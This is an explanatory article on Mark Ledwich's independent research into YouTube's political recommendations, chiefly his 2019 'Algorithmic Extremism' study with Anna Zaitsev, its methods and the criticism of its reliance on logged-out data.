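# Mark Ledwich, software engineer and independent YouTube researcher

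## From software developer to YouTube researcher, 2018 to 2019

Mark Ledwich is a software engineer from Brisbane, Australia, who studies which political videos YouTube suggests to its viewers. He started in 2018, working alone, and drew wide attention in December 2019 with a paper he wrote with Anna Zaitsev, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Journalists and academics had warned that YouTube's suggestions cause radicalization, a shift toward extreme political views. In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) concluded that the suggestions instead push viewers toward mainstream channels.

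That paper lists Zaitsev with a school and a university, and Ledwich with a city and an e-mail address at his own domain. HuffPost's *YouTube's Conspiracy Theory Crackdown Has One Big Winner*, from about August 2019, describes him as a software engineer in Brisbane. The podcast Other Life billed him as an "independent data scientist." Neither named an employer, past or present, and Ledwich gave none in the paper.

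### What the recommender does

YouTube's recommendation algorithm, or recommender, is the machine-learned system that chooses the videos on a viewer's home page and in the list next to the current video. With autoplay on, the next video starts without a click. YouTube's engineers have said recommendations account for 70 percent of all views, a figure Ledwich and Zaitsev repeat.

The system uses the video on the screen and the viewer's watch history to predict which videos the viewer is likely to click on and keep watching. It also counts signs of satisfaction, such as likes, and gives recent and popular videos an advantage.

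Someone who visits YouTube with no account and no viewing history gets logged-out recommendations, which depend on the current video and on what is popular in general. An account with a history gets personalized recommendations, which also depend on what that account has watched. If a first-time visitor and someone who has spent a year watching white nationalist channels open the same clip of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, their recommendations may differ a good deal, so the first list is not a reliable guide to the second.

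Logged-out suggestions are much easier for a researcher to collect than personalized ones. A program can collect them automatically, and a journalist can see them in a browser's incognito window, as HuffPost did when it checked 100 videos from 20 conspiracy channels. Personalized suggestions are tied to people's accounts, so an outsider needs the cooperation of the account holders or YouTube. Ledwich collected logged-out suggestions from the start.

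### The claims he reacted to

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known case against YouTube in "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer," an essay published in the *New York Times* in March 2018. Rebecca Lewis, another critic of the platform, later summarized Tufekci's theory in an essay excerpted in MediaWell's *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*. In her account, YouTube nudges people toward more and more extreme versions of whatever they came for, to keep them watching. This does little harm with most subjects, but with politics it can lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" of suggestions to conspiracy theories or white supremacist propaganda.

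The idea spread quickly. In *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, published in *Fortune* on 11 March, Morris (2018) wrote that YouTube would probably nudge people who searched for a political topic toward extreme or false material. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who had worked on the recommendation system, also supported the idea. He had built AlgoTransparency, a database that tracked what the system promoted, and The Markup later traced years of similar analyses back to his work.

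Lewis's own report, *Alternative Influence*, made a rather different argument. Published in September 2018 by Data & Society, a non-profit research institute in New York, it described an "Alternative Influence Network" of YouTubers who shared an opposition to "visions of social progress" and often appeared on one another's shows. The network included 65 influencers on 81 channels, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s summary (CJR, 2018). Its members ranged from mainstream conservatives such as Shapiro to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Lewis's evidence was mostly about who invited whom, and how an audience that trusted one host might come to trust that host's guests. She has since argued that YouTube could remove its recommender and still be one of the largest sources of far-right propaganda online.

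Kevin Roose's "The Making of a YouTube Radical," published in the *New York Times* in June 2019, told the story of Caleb Cain, a 26-year-old who, according to Podcast Review, went from "mild Obama supporter" to believing racist far-right conspiracies. Cain gave Roose four years of his viewing history. Roose went through all of it and plotted the path Cain had taken, according to the notes to Big Technology Podcast's *Does YouTube Radicalize?* (2021). Ledwich never had this kind of evidence from a real, personalized account. But it came from one man, and a viewing history cannot show what Cain would have watched if YouTube had suggested something else.

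Ledwich was already at work by the time Roose's article appeared. The report that set him going was Lewis's.

### The first analysis

The *Recfluence* page on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms dates Ledwich's public code repository to 9 October 2018, about three weeks after the *Columbia Journalism Review* wrote up Lewis's findings. He described the project as "An analysis of YouTube's political influence through recommendations."

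Ledwich almost certainly wrote *The Right Wing vs. the Left Wing on YouTube*, a first-person essay in International Policy Digest. Its method and findings match those that Lucas Holtvluwer, a writer for the Canadian outlet *The Post Millennial*, attributed to him by name. In the essay, Ledwich complained that Lewis had blurred the distinctions between people whose views differ fundamentally, and that she had counted even debates and disagreements as influence. He proposed to redraw her network using recommendations, which YouTube itself controls. They are public, and a program can count them. Guest appearances, he argued, reveal little about the platform's influence and are hard to record reliably.

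Ledwich included channels with more than 10,000 subscribers and a significant focus on American politics or cultural commentary. Holtvluwer, in *Does YouTube facilitate right-wing radicalization?*, put the threshold at 30 percent of a channel's commentary. Ledwich then sorted the channels into left, center and right based on the labels YouTubers gave themselves, their open support for Democrats or Republicans, and one-sided coverage of divisive events such as Brett Kavanaugh's appointment to the Supreme Court. He also compared their positions with a list of issues on the website ISideWith. He acknowledged that the sorting took some judgment and that he had probably missed some channels.

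The recommendations came through YouTube's application programming interface (API), which lets other software request data from the site. These requests carry no viewing history, so the recommendations were those for a logged-out viewer. Ledwich drew each channel as a circle, sized by its views during the year, and placed channels that recommended each other close together. Visitors to an interactive version could look up any channel and see where its recommendations went.

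Ledwich had expected to confirm his belief that the right dominated YouTube. He found that the right had more channels but the left had more views in 2018, largely because television hosts such as John Oliver and Trevor Noah put their shows on the site. Each side received recommendations roughly in proportion to the views it already had, which he called politically neutral.

Holtvluwer read too much into that finding. He reported that a viewer who started with right-wing videos was twice as likely to get left-wing suggestions as the reverse, and he took this for a path leading "away from the Right and towards the Left." But audience size alone can produce such a gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that left-wing videos draw 60 of every 100 views, right-wing videos 30 and centrist videos 10, and that the recommender suggests videos in those proportions whatever is playing. A viewer of a right-wing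 video then gets left-wing suggestions 60 percent of the time, while a viewer of a left-wing video gets right-wing suggestions 30 percent of the time. The first rate is twice the second even though the recommender has no political lean. The total flows in the two directions are equal, because twice as many people start on the left.

The three categories also revealed little about extremism. Shapiro and Spencer both counted as right, so a count of traffic between left, center and right would miss a viewer who moved from one to the other. Ledwich saw this difficulty, and in a heading he called it "unclear" whether Lewis's "reactionary right" leads viewers to the far right. He offered only an impression that recommendations tended to run from less popular channels to more mainstream ones, and he left open whether they increased existing polarization. In Holtvluwer's article, this became a flat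 statement that the turning of young viewers toward right-wing extremism was "not happening at all."

Ledwich was bolder about Dave Rubin, a talk-show host who calls himself a classical liberal. Lewis had connected Rubin to a white nationalist through a guest they had in common, the YouTuber Sargon of Akkad. Ledwich answered that any two people in a densely connected network are linked by a short path, so one such path means little. He looked at recommendations and found that Rubin's channel received more from far-right channels than it sent to them. Most of the recommendations it sent went to mainstream conservative and centrist channels. This is a fair reply to the claim that YouTube's software leads Rubin's viewers to white nationalists, but it doesn't address Lewis's point about guests, because Ledwich had chosen not to count them.

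In an e-mail to *The Post Millennial*, he summed up the analysis more confidently than he had in the essay. He wrote that more people were watching left-leaning content than center and right combined, and that "the recommendation algorithm appears Left/Right neutral." He said that channels Lewis had described as pathways to radicalization, including Rubin's, were "actually a moderating influence." Holtvluwer presented this as a debunking of a "false narrative" and attacked "the far-left" for trying to shut down debate. The outlet was taking a side, so its article is better evidence of what Ledwich said than of what he had shown. The article's date is uncertain, but it refers to Kavanaugh and to that autumn's migrant caravan, so it was published no earlier than October 2018.

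### Working without an institution

Ledwich published his code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it, and posted his arguments on Medium. A listing for one of his interviews, Let's Play Index's *[Interview] Mark Ledwich*, links to the repository, his Recfluence website and a page on Patreon, where supporters can pay a creator directly. How much money the Patreon page raised is not public.

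By the summer of 2019 reporters were asking Ledwich for data. YouTube had changed its recommender that January to promote fewer conspiracy theories, and HuffPost wanted to know where the traffic had gone. Ledwich's figures showed that the channels of two well-known conspiracy theorists, Mark Dice and Gary Franchi, were now sending large numbers of viewers to Fox News. He was pleased that conspiracy channels were getting less traffic but unhappy that Fox was "getting way more." He added that conspiracy channels had previously been "often recommending each other." A count by left, center and right would hardly have registered this loop. His remark also shows that the recommender he measured in 2018 differed somewhat from the one he and Zaitsev wrote about a year later.

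Ledwich also reached an audience through podcasts. Justin Murphy, the host of *Other Life*, runs a community for people who pursue intellectual work outside universities, and My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Other Life* describes Ledwich as a longtime member. The description is from his second appearance, on 24 February 2023, when he was promoting a later website, Transparency.tube. The date of his first appearance is less certain. Other Life's notes for that episode mention his map of political channels and his Medium articles but not his paper with Zaitsev, which suggests that Murphy recorded the episode before December 2019.

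Ledwich's stated motives were to inform people and to oppose censorship. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, he wrote that his main effort was "to make sure people know what is happening." His essay in International Policy Digest is more heated. Lewis had urged YouTube to judge channels by their guests as well as their content, and Ledwich called such demands for censorship "intolerant, partisan, and extreme." He thought the label "reactionary" was so loose that it covered a large part of the American public, and cited a survey of 8,000 Americans by the group More in Common, which classed only 8 percent of the population as progressive activists.

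He also criticized YouTubers who present the worst conduct of progressive activists as typical of the left, and he finished by recommending several left-wing channels, including that of Ezra Klein, whose article on the reactionary right he had just disputed. So he was not writing as a partisan of the right. But he had a stake in the argument before he had a result, which is a reason to look closely at how he chose and labeled the channels he studied. Other people could do so because he published his data and code.

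After Roose's article, Ledwich shifted his criticism from Lewis to the press. He accused the *New York Times* of spreading "the myth of YouTube algorithmic radicalization," as CJR's *The YouTube ‘radicalization engine’ debate continues* (2020) reported, and wrote that "old media titans" were caught in echo chambers of their own making.

By then Ledwich had a co-author, Zaitsev, who held a university post. They did not explain in their paper how they met or came to work together. In the acknowledgements they thanked Murphy, Cody Moser and Brenton Milne for commenting on early drafts and helping with the editing.

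## The 2019 study with Anna Zaitsev

Before studying YouTube, Zaitsev researched how companies build software. *Anna Zaitsev*, a publication list on the website CSAuthors, includes papers on outsourcing and project management between 2011 and 2018, and none on political media before 2020. She later discussed the study on Tech Policy Podcast's *How Algorithms Can Fight Extremism*, which gave her affiliation as Berkeley's School of Information.

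Zaitsev and Ledwich did not say in the paper who had done what, except that both labeled channels. Much of the design came from Ledwich's 2018 analysis, including the subscriber threshold, the list of issues from ISideWith and the use of Kavanaugh's nomination to tell left from right. Zaitsev had been publishing academic work for eight years, so she presumably knew how to turn the project into a paper.

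Ledwich and Zaitsev posted the paper on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before peer review, on 24 December 2019. They also submitted it to *First Monday*, an online journal, and the bibliography dblp lists it in volume 25, number 3 (March 2020). The first press reports and critiques discussed the December version, and the figures below come from it.

Ledwich and Zaitsev wanted a more direct measure than earlier researchers had used. Ribeiro and colleagues had tracked people who comment on political videos and found that some moved from the "intellectual dark web," a loose set of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects, to channels further right. Ledwich and Zaitsev objected that few viewers comment. The most popular video of the psychologist Jordan Peterson, for example, had 4.7 million views and about 10,000 comments. A comment also doesn't always mean agreement.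 Counting recommendations avoids both problems, but it doesn't show what viewers did, whereas tracking commenters shows that some people moved between channels, though not why.

### Channels and recommendations

The criteria for including channels were similar to those in 2018. Channels needed more than 10,000 subscribers and more than 30 percent of their content on US politics or culture. Ledwich and Zaitsev also included smaller channels that averaged over 10,000 views a month. They put the total at 816 in the body of the paper and at "nearly 800" in the abstract, while Tubefilter (2019) reported 768 channels and more than 23 million recommended videos. The difference of 48 channels is small relative to the total but larger than the white nationalist group, which had 37 channels.

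Ledwich and Zaitsev built their list of channels from sites that rate the political bias of news outlets, from blogs and from earlier academic studies. Then they followed YouTube's recommendations from channel to channel, adding any that met the criteria, until they found no more. They compared this to snowball sampling, in which a researcher asks each interviewee to suggest others. Following recommendations is a sensible way to find channels that nobody has listed, but it can miss those that YouTube rarely recommends.

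Ledwich and Zaitsev used YouTube's API to collect basic facts about each channel, such as its number of subscribers. YouTube limited how much API data they could collect and how long they could keep it, so they also used a scraper, a program that reads web pages automatically. The scraper ran every day and recorded each video's views, likes, title, captions and recommendations. As in 2018, they collected all the recommendations without logging in.

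### Eighteen labels, thirteen groups

Ledwich, Zaitsev and a volunteer who knew political YouTube well labeled the channels. They could give a channel up to four of eighteen labels, and a label counted if at least two of the three chose it. White Identitarian covered channels that took pride in the superiority of "whites" and Western civilization, such as Richard Spencer's. Conspiracy covered those that regularly promoted various conspiracy theories. Anti-SJW, short for "anti–social justice warrior," covered those that spent much of their time criticizing social justice activism.

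The labelers had to judge each channel by its own videos and ignore what others said about it. Some channels declared their politics in an introduction. For the rest, the labelers looked at how the hosts treated divisive subjects, as Ledwich had done in 2018. On average, each labeler watched more than 60 hours of video, or about four and a half minutes for each of the 816 channels. That is rather little time to classify a host who mixes extremism with jokes, though it is plenty for CNN.

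Ledwich and Zaitsev checked the labels with the intraclass correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and anything under 0.4 is poor. They reported good agreement on most labels but low scores for Provocateur, Anti-Whiteness, Revolutionary and Educational. They suggested that labelers had hesitated to use the harsher labels without consistent evidence. They also noted that the labelers gave the same answer in a very high percentage of cases, but this is weak evidence that a rare label is reliable. If each labeler called ten channels Revolutionary and no two picked the same one, all three would still agree on 786 of the 816 channels, or 96 percent, because none of them would have applied the label to those channels.

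The four poor labels had a limited effect on the analysis. Ledwich and Zaitsev merged the eighteen labels into thirteen groups, plus an Unclassified remainder. Revolutionary and Educational had no group of their own. They used Provocateur to help separate Provocative Anti-SJW from plain Anti-SJW, and put Anti-Whiteness into Social Justice. The main findings about extremism depend on Conspiracy and White Identitarian, which were not among the four poor labels.

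The definitions show where Ledwich and Zaitsev's sympathies lay. A Social Justice channel promotes, among other things, "the restriction of ideas and words you can say in polite society," while an Anti-SJW channel has "a positive view of the marketplace of ideas." Few people on the social justice side would accept those definitions. The wording doesn't change any count, but the placement of the Anti-SJW group matters. Ledwich and Zaitsev included it with the right when they counted right-wing channels, then called it centrist when they described where viewers of White Identitarian videos were sent. They also noted that it overlaps heavily with the intellectual dark web, the group that some of Ribeiro's commenters had left for the right. An Anti-SJW video is a milder choice for a viewer of white nationalist videos, but it could be a CNN viewer's first step toward more extreme videos. Ledwich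 and Zaitsev judged the radicalization claims mainly by the two most extreme groups.

### From recommendations to impressions

A list of recommendations on a video with a million views reaches more people than the same list on a video with a hundred. Ledwich and Zaitsev therefore estimated impressions, an impression being one showing of a recommendation to a viewer. Only YouTube knows the true number. Their formula, which they applied to pairs of videos and then added up by channel and group, was:

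impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × A's views × 10

Ledwich and Zaitsev multiplied by 10 because they counted the top ten recommendations beside each video. In an invented example, channel A has 1,000 views and 15 percent of its recommendations go to channel B, so A sends B 0.15 × 1,000 × 10 = 1,500 impressions. Channel B has 400 views and sends 10 percent of its recommendations to A, so B sends A 0.10 × 400 × 10 = 400 impressions. The net flow to B is 1,100 impressions. Ledwich and Zaitsev called this difference algorithmic advantage, though recommendation advantage is a plainer name.

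The measure corrects for the effect of audience size, which misled Holtvluwer. If YouTube recommended channels strictly in proportion to their views, the net flow between any two channels would be zero. An advantage therefore means that a channel receives more recommendations than its popularity alone would explain.

The formula also has weaknesses. It gives the tenth recommendation in the list the same weight as the first and ignores whether anyone clicks. A's views include those of people with long viewing histories, but the percentages come from a scraper with no history. A net figure also hides the smaller of the two flows. In the example, it shows B well ahead but leaves out the 400 times B's viewers saw A recommended.

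### The four claims

The authors boiled down what journalists and academics had said about YouTube to four claims and gave a verdict on each.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Radical bubbles: recommendations lead viewers of radical content to watch more of the same than they otherwise would | Partly supported |
| Right-wing advantage: the recommender prefers right-wing content | Not supported |
| Radicalization influence: the recommender exposes viewers to more extreme content than they would otherwise seek out | Not supported |
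| Right-wing radicalization pathway: viewers of mainstream and center-left channels get recommendations for extreme right-wing content | Not supported |

Most of the audience was already watching mainstream channels. Center/Left Mainstream Media, which includes late-night talk shows and the *New York Times*'s channel, had 22 million views a day. Anti-SJW, the largest group outside the mainstream, had 5.6 million, and its two biggest channels belonged to the podcast host Joe Rogan. The 37 White Identitarian channels had about a third as many views as the Libertarian group, which had almost the same number of channels.

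The study's design is best suited to testing whether YouTube favors right-wing channels, because that claim concerns what YouTube recommends, not what viewers would do. When Ledwich and Zaitsev sorted the channels into left, center and right, the left and center had an advantage and the right had a disadvantage. In the finer groups, though, the main division was between broadcasters and independent YouTubers. Partisan Right, which includes Fox News, gained a net 16.9 million impressions from other right-leaning groups and lost only 2.9 million to Partisan Left. It also gained a net 5.5 million from Conspiracy channels. Small left-wing channels were at a disadvantage too, with the Social Justice group losing a net 5.2 million impressions a day to Center/Left Mainstream Media. In 2018 Ledwich had found that each side got roughly its share. The 2019 claim is stronger, but it concerns a recommender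 that YouTube had changed since then.

Ledwich and Zaitsev contradicted themselves about the flow between the two largest groups. In one passage they described a "pipeline" running through Center/Left Mainstream Media to Partisan Left, but in another they said Partisan Left sent the mainstream group 3.4 million more impressions than it got back. Whichever passage is wrong, the error concerns two mostly mainstream groups and has no bearing on extremism.

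Their main evidence against a pathway to the far right was that Fox News received more than half of the recommendations that other channels sent to Partisan Right, which they attributed to a shortage of other mainstream outlets on the right. This is evidence against the fear that YouTube was sending CNN's viewers to Spencer. It is weaker evidence against the fourth claim as they worded it, because they described extreme right-wing content as "content that aims to disparage left-wing or centrist narratives." They defined Partisan Right channels as those that criticize only Democrats, and 11 percent of the recommendations from Center/Left Mainstream Media went to such channels, so the claim, read literally, has some support in their data. They also counted single steps from one video to the next, although a pathway is a series of steps.

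The study's verdict on radical bubbles is odd because the support for it came from mainstream channels, which are hardly radical. Center/Left Mainstream Media kept 51 percent of its recommendations within the group, and another 18.2 percent went to Partisan Left. Very few recommendations stayed inside the Conspiracy and White Identitarian groups, where a bubble would matter. But a low percentage can still be high for a small group. Suppose white nationalist channels had 0.5 percent of all views and 3 percent of their recommendations went to one another. Their viewers would then see such channels recommended six times as often as popularity alone would explain.

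In their second appendix, Ledwich and Zaitsev wrote that many recommendations from fringe groups, including White Identitarian, went to "non-political" channels, and they took this as a move toward less contentious material. They defined non-political channels as those outside their labeled categories, so a white nationalist channel too small to qualify for the study would seem to count as non-political.

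The paper's most striking evidence is on radicalization influence. Conspiracy and White Identitarian channels received almost no recommendations from other groups, and most recommendations on their own videos led to Partisan Right, Center/Left Mainstream Media and Partisan Left. This is hard to reconcile with a recommender that pushes every visitor toward the extremes. However, "almost no" needs a number, because a tiny share can still be many recommendations. By the paper's formula, 22 million daily views produce 220 million impressions. If one in a thousand went to a white nationalist channel, mainstream viewers would see 220,000 such recommendations a day.

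### What viewers would otherwise watch

Two of the four claims contain the word "otherwise." Testing them requires comparing what people watch on YouTube with what the same people would watch if its recommendations were different or absent. The study could not make that comparison because the scraper recorded what YouTube recommended, and Ledwich and Zaitsev had no data on what anyone chose to watch, with or without those recommendations.

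Suppose, for example, that 50 people a day would find a white nationalist channel on their own, through a search or a friend. If YouTube recommended channels in proportion to their popularity, 200 would find it. The actual recommender demotes it, so 80 find it. The channel is at a disadvantage by Ledwich's measure, but its audience is still 60 percent larger than it would be without recommendations.

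Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania later made a comparison of this kind. They used bots, programs that watch videos automatically, according to a profile of Hosseinmardi by Wharton, the university's business school. Some bots repeated what real people had watched, while "counterfactual" bots followed fixed rules. The team attributed the difference between them to the users' own preferences. Ledwich and Zaitsev had at most half of such a comparison, because their scraper didn't watch videos as a person would or build up a viewing history.

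Ledwich and Zaitsev were also inconsistent about how much they had shown. Their summary table lists three of the claims as "not supported," which is fair for the radicalization influence claim if it means that these data give no reason to believe it. But in the text they wrote that the data "refute" all three, and in the abstract that the recommender "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content. They also concluded that most views are directed to left-leaning mainstream content, based on YouTube's statement that recommendations account for 70 percent of views. That conclusion would follow only if more than 71 percent of recommended views went there. Even from Center/Left Mainstream Media, only 69 percent of recommendations went to that group and Partisan Left combined, and the 70 percent figure covers all of YouTube, including music and games.

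Ledwich and Zaitsev named two limitations. They called the main one their reliance on logged-out recommendations. They expected recommendations to fit a viewer more closely with each video watched, and had seen this happen, but could not collect data from individual accounts. Earlier in the paper, they had written that they did not expect a "drastic difference" between logged-out and personalized recommendations. McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, rewrote their abstract so that it covered only viewers new to YouTube. The second limitation was that labeling is partly subjective, and Ledwich and Zaitsev invited corrections.

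Ledwich and Zaitsev were more careful to limit their result in time, describing the algorithm "at the current state." Others have since dropped that limit. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) cites the study as suggesting a decline in rabbit hole effects, but showing a decline requires an earlier measurement for comparison, and the 2019 study reports data from only one period.

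Ledwich and Zaitsev ended the paper by suggesting that YouTube might be wrong to delete extremist channels, because their makers move to sites such as BitChute, where no recommender leads viewers back toward the center. They agreed with the political scientists Munger and Phillips that critics should look at both the supply of radical videos and the demand for them. They collected no data on BitChute or on what happens to an audience after a deletion.

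On Twitter, Ledwich went further than the paper, announcing that YouTube's algorithm "has a deradicalizing influence" and that it "DESTROYS" conspiracy theorists and white identitarians, Tubefilter reported. Zaitsev told the outlet FFWD, "We don't really claim that it does deradicalize." She said they had only called it a leap to say that the algorithm radicalizes, and that people on Twitter had exaggerated the rest. Her account is close to what the evidence supports, though their abstract makes a stronger claim. She disputed FFWD's statement that she was distancing herself from Ledwich.

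## The objection to logged-out data, and the replies

Critics immediately attacked the paper, mainly because Ledwich and Zaitsev had collected their data without logging in to YouTube. Tubefilter called this the study's "fatal issue." Zeynep Tufekci, whose essay the study set out to answer, mocked "anyone pretending to study recommendation algorithms without being logged in" in a tweet that Quartz reproduced. Julia Alexander, a journalist who covers digital media, asked other reporters not to write about the study, and many people who thought YouTube was innocent protested.

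### No users and no model of a user

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had spent a year studying radicalization on YouTube with a group of students, made the objection most fully. He argued on Twitter that a study must either follow real users or model their behavior, and that Ledwich and Zaitsev had done neither. "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization," he wrote. They had collected the suggestions shown beside a sample of videos but left out the home page, which YouTube personalizes for each viewer.

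The rabbit hole that worried Tufekci and Roose is a loop in which a viewer picks a video, YouTube changes its suggestions in response, and the viewer picks again from the new list. The 2019 scraper recorded many lists of suggestions, but each was for a visitor with no watch history.

Even a crude model of viewer behavior would have shown more than Ledwich and Zaitsev's counts of single steps. In *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023) simulated a viewer who picks each video at random from the suggestions and has a fixed chance of leaving after each one. If that chance is 5 percent, the viewer watches 20 videos on average, and the researchers add up how harmful those videos are. They pointed out that a viewer who clicks away from a harmful video may come back to one later, which counting single steps cannot detect. But the simulated viewer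 has no preferences, and the suggestions in the simulation do not adapt to its choices, so this model would not have satisfied Narayanan either.

Tubefilter overstated Ledwich's point when it wrote that the recommender is incapable of leading a logged-out visitor to increasingly radical content. Logged-out recommendations depend on the video being watched, so a visitor who keeps clicking could still reach extreme content. But the study found that extreme channels received almost no recommendations from other groups.

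Narayanan and his students had concluded that there is "no good way for external researchers to quantitatively study radicalization." He thought YouTube itself could do so only in a very limited way. If he was right, no measurement supported Tufekci's theory either. His objection rules out the claim in Ledwich's tweet about a "deradicalizing influence," but not Zaitsev's more cautious statement that it is "a leap" to say the algorithm radicalizes.

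Ledwich and Zaitsev replied to Narayanan in a joint post on Medium. According to Quartz, they wrote that they had "real-world feedback": conspiracy theorists were complaining that YouTube was sending their traffic to Fox News. They also argued that counting recommendations was useful in itself and could inform more qualitative research. The complaints suggest that YouTube's demotion of conspiracy channels reached beyond first-time visitors, because a channel's traffic comes from actual viewers, many of whom have accounts and viewing histories. But a channel can lose traffic overall while its most devoted viewers keep getting the same suggestions.

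### Does personalization average out?

In the paper, Ledwich and Zaitsev based their confidence on a description of the recommender by YouTube's engineers. They thought it would be "counter-intuitive" for the company to apply vastly different criteria to people with and without accounts. McCann found that the description lists a viewer's watch history, demographics, time and location among the system's inputs. YouTube can therefore apply the same criteria to everyone and still recommend very different videos, because watch history is one of the criteria.

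The authors also replied that personalization should roughly average out, because some viewers get more extreme suggestions than a logged-out visitor and others get milder ones. That assumption is reasonable for studying total traffic, such as whether YouTube favors Fox News over independent channels, but poor for studying radicalization, which may involve very few people.

Ballard (2023), in *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem*, suggested that YouTube may promote harmful videos only to the people most likely to believe them, which an average would hide. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 of every 100 logged-out suggestions lead to white nationalist channels. Among 1,000 viewers with accounts, 980 could get 1 such suggestion in 100 while the other 20 get 51 in 100. The average would still be 2 in 100, the same as in the logged-out data.

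Later work tested how much an account changes the suggestions. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of election misinformation with 99 participants, compared "up next" trails from people's ordinary browser windows with trails from incognito windows. A trail is the series of videos that comes from following one suggestion after another. The trails were "highly dissimilar" as measured by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of videos two lists share by the number that appear in either. For example, two lists of ten that share two videos contain 18 different videos, so their index is 2/18, or 0.11.

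That weakens the claim that there was no "drastic difference," but doesn't settle the matter. Ledwich and Zaitsev compared groups of channels, and two lists with no videos in common can still contain the same proportion of CNN videos. The more damaging result comes from *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, an experiment on YouTube, Reddit and the social network Gab that took personalization into account. It found that YouTube promoted extreme content to accounts with a history.

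McCann's objection was narrower than Narayanan's. He thought the data valuable, since YouTube publishes little about what its system suggests, and he accepted the findings for people new to the site. He objected only when Ledwich and Zaitsev extended them to everyone else. His criticism succeeds, because they had no real answer to it apart from the averaging argument and had acknowledged the limitation themselves. The findings for new users are still useful, because some of the warnings of 2018 were about ordinary people who look up a political subject and immediately get extreme suggestions, and logged-out data are suitable for checking those warnings.

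### Rival claims and personal histories

Ledwich also told CJR that much of the research behind the radicalization theory had itself used anonymous data, partly because personalized data are so hard to get. He gave Chaslot's AlgoTransparency as one example, but that example is doubtful because Quartz described the site as using "multiple logins."

Ledwich had a better precedent in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), the comment study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. It also collected more than 2 million video recommendations, and it states that these "do not account for personalization." *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) explains that using non-personalized data was so common because capturing personalization, the core mechanism to study, requires following many separate profiles. *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* calls the reliance on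 such data "an evident limitation" of most research in the field.

Ledwich's reply is effective against anyone who cited logged-out recommendation data and then dismissed his, but it does not strengthen his own evidence. If logged-out recommendations cannot show that YouTube radicalizes its regular viewers, they cannot show that it moderates them either.

The reply also does not answer the objection from Roose, whose evidence was Caleb Cain's own account. "Personalized, logged-in, longitudinal data is how radicalization has to be understood," Roose wrote, because that is how people experience it. Ledwich's only answer was that such data were scarce, which was true. Quartz suggested that YouTube disclose how often it recommends each video. That would have replaced Ledwich's estimates of impressions with actual counts, but the counts would not have shown who saw a recommendation or what they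 had watched before it.

Roose was right about the kind of data needed to answer the question, but one man's viewing history was not enough. In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger asked how different the recommender would have needed to be to prevent Cain's radicalization. Cain watched a recommended video by a popular far-right YouTuber, then many more, and later saw the same man on Joe Rogan's podcast. Munger doubted that any recommendation system, human or automatic, would have kept Cain from coming across him. Roose and Ledwich later debated the question on Big Technology Podcast.

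### A recommender that had already changed

Other critics said that Ledwich's measurements might have been correct but came too late. YouTube had changed its recommender in January 2019, after bad press in the *Times* and elsewhere, and Ledwich described the paper as a study of the "late 2019 algorithm." YouTube said that its changes had led users to interact with 70 percent less borderline content, its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules, but CJR noted that the company gave no exact numbers. Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* reported another claim, that people spent at least 50 percent less time on prejudiced videos through recommendations, and found little public evidence for it.

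Ledwich agreed that the system had changed. He divided its history into three phases, which he called clickbait, view-neutral and authoritative. The recommender first rewarded videos that attracted clicks, then suggested channels roughly in line with their view counts, and finally favored established outlets. He also conceded that press criticism had helped cause the change.

The phases fit his own measurements from 2018 and 2019, but they weaken his case against the newspapers. Tufekci wrote in March 2018, and most of Cain's four years of viewing must also have come before the change, so a measurement from late 2019 cannot show that either account was a myth. Ledwich's earlier data also contained something like a bubble, made up of conspiracy channels that led to one another. If the press helped to end that, the coverage he called a "myth-filled crusade" produced a result he welcomed.

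A reader later suggested to Ledwich that repeating the comment study with comments posted after the change could show what effect the old recommender had had. If people kept moving to extreme channels at the same rate, although YouTube now recommended those channels less, recommendations had probably not been the cause, whereas a slowdown would mean they had probably played a part. Ledwich answered that only experiments could reveal the real influence of recommendations, and that only YouTube could run them at that point. This was close to Narayanan's view of what outsiders can learn. Chaslot took part in a different before-and-after comparison, *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020).

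### The follow-up with personalized accounts

Ledwich and Zaitsev later tested personalized accounts. Ledwich said they had begun collecting data in November, probably of 2020. Their paper with Anton Laukemper, "Radical bubbles on YouTube? Revisiting algorithmic extremism with personalised recommendations," came out in *First Monday* in 2022.

The title refers back to the radical bubbles claim, the only one of the four that the 2019 paper had partly supported. Personalized data also matters most for testing this claim, because a bubble forms around what a viewer has already watched. Coupette and colleagues cite the new paper with work on filter bubbles, in which a recommender keeps giving people more of what they already favor. They cite a separate group of papers on radicalization. A viewer can be in a bubble without being radicalized. A devoted Fox viewer who gets only Fox, for example,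 has not moved toward an extreme.

Personalized accounts answer McCann's objection, at least in principle, but only part of Narayanan's, because the researcher still has to decide what each account watches, and a real person might choose differently.

### What other teams found

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had the strongest early evidence that people moved toward more extreme content. They gathered more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. Virgilio Almeida, a member of the team, told CJR that "users consistently migrate from milder to more extreme content." Ledwich objected that they had not measured movement in the other direction, so the apparent drift to the right might be ordinary turnover. This is a fair criticism of any claim about the audience as a whole, but it matters less for the people who moved, because they had become more extreme whether or not others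 were leaving.

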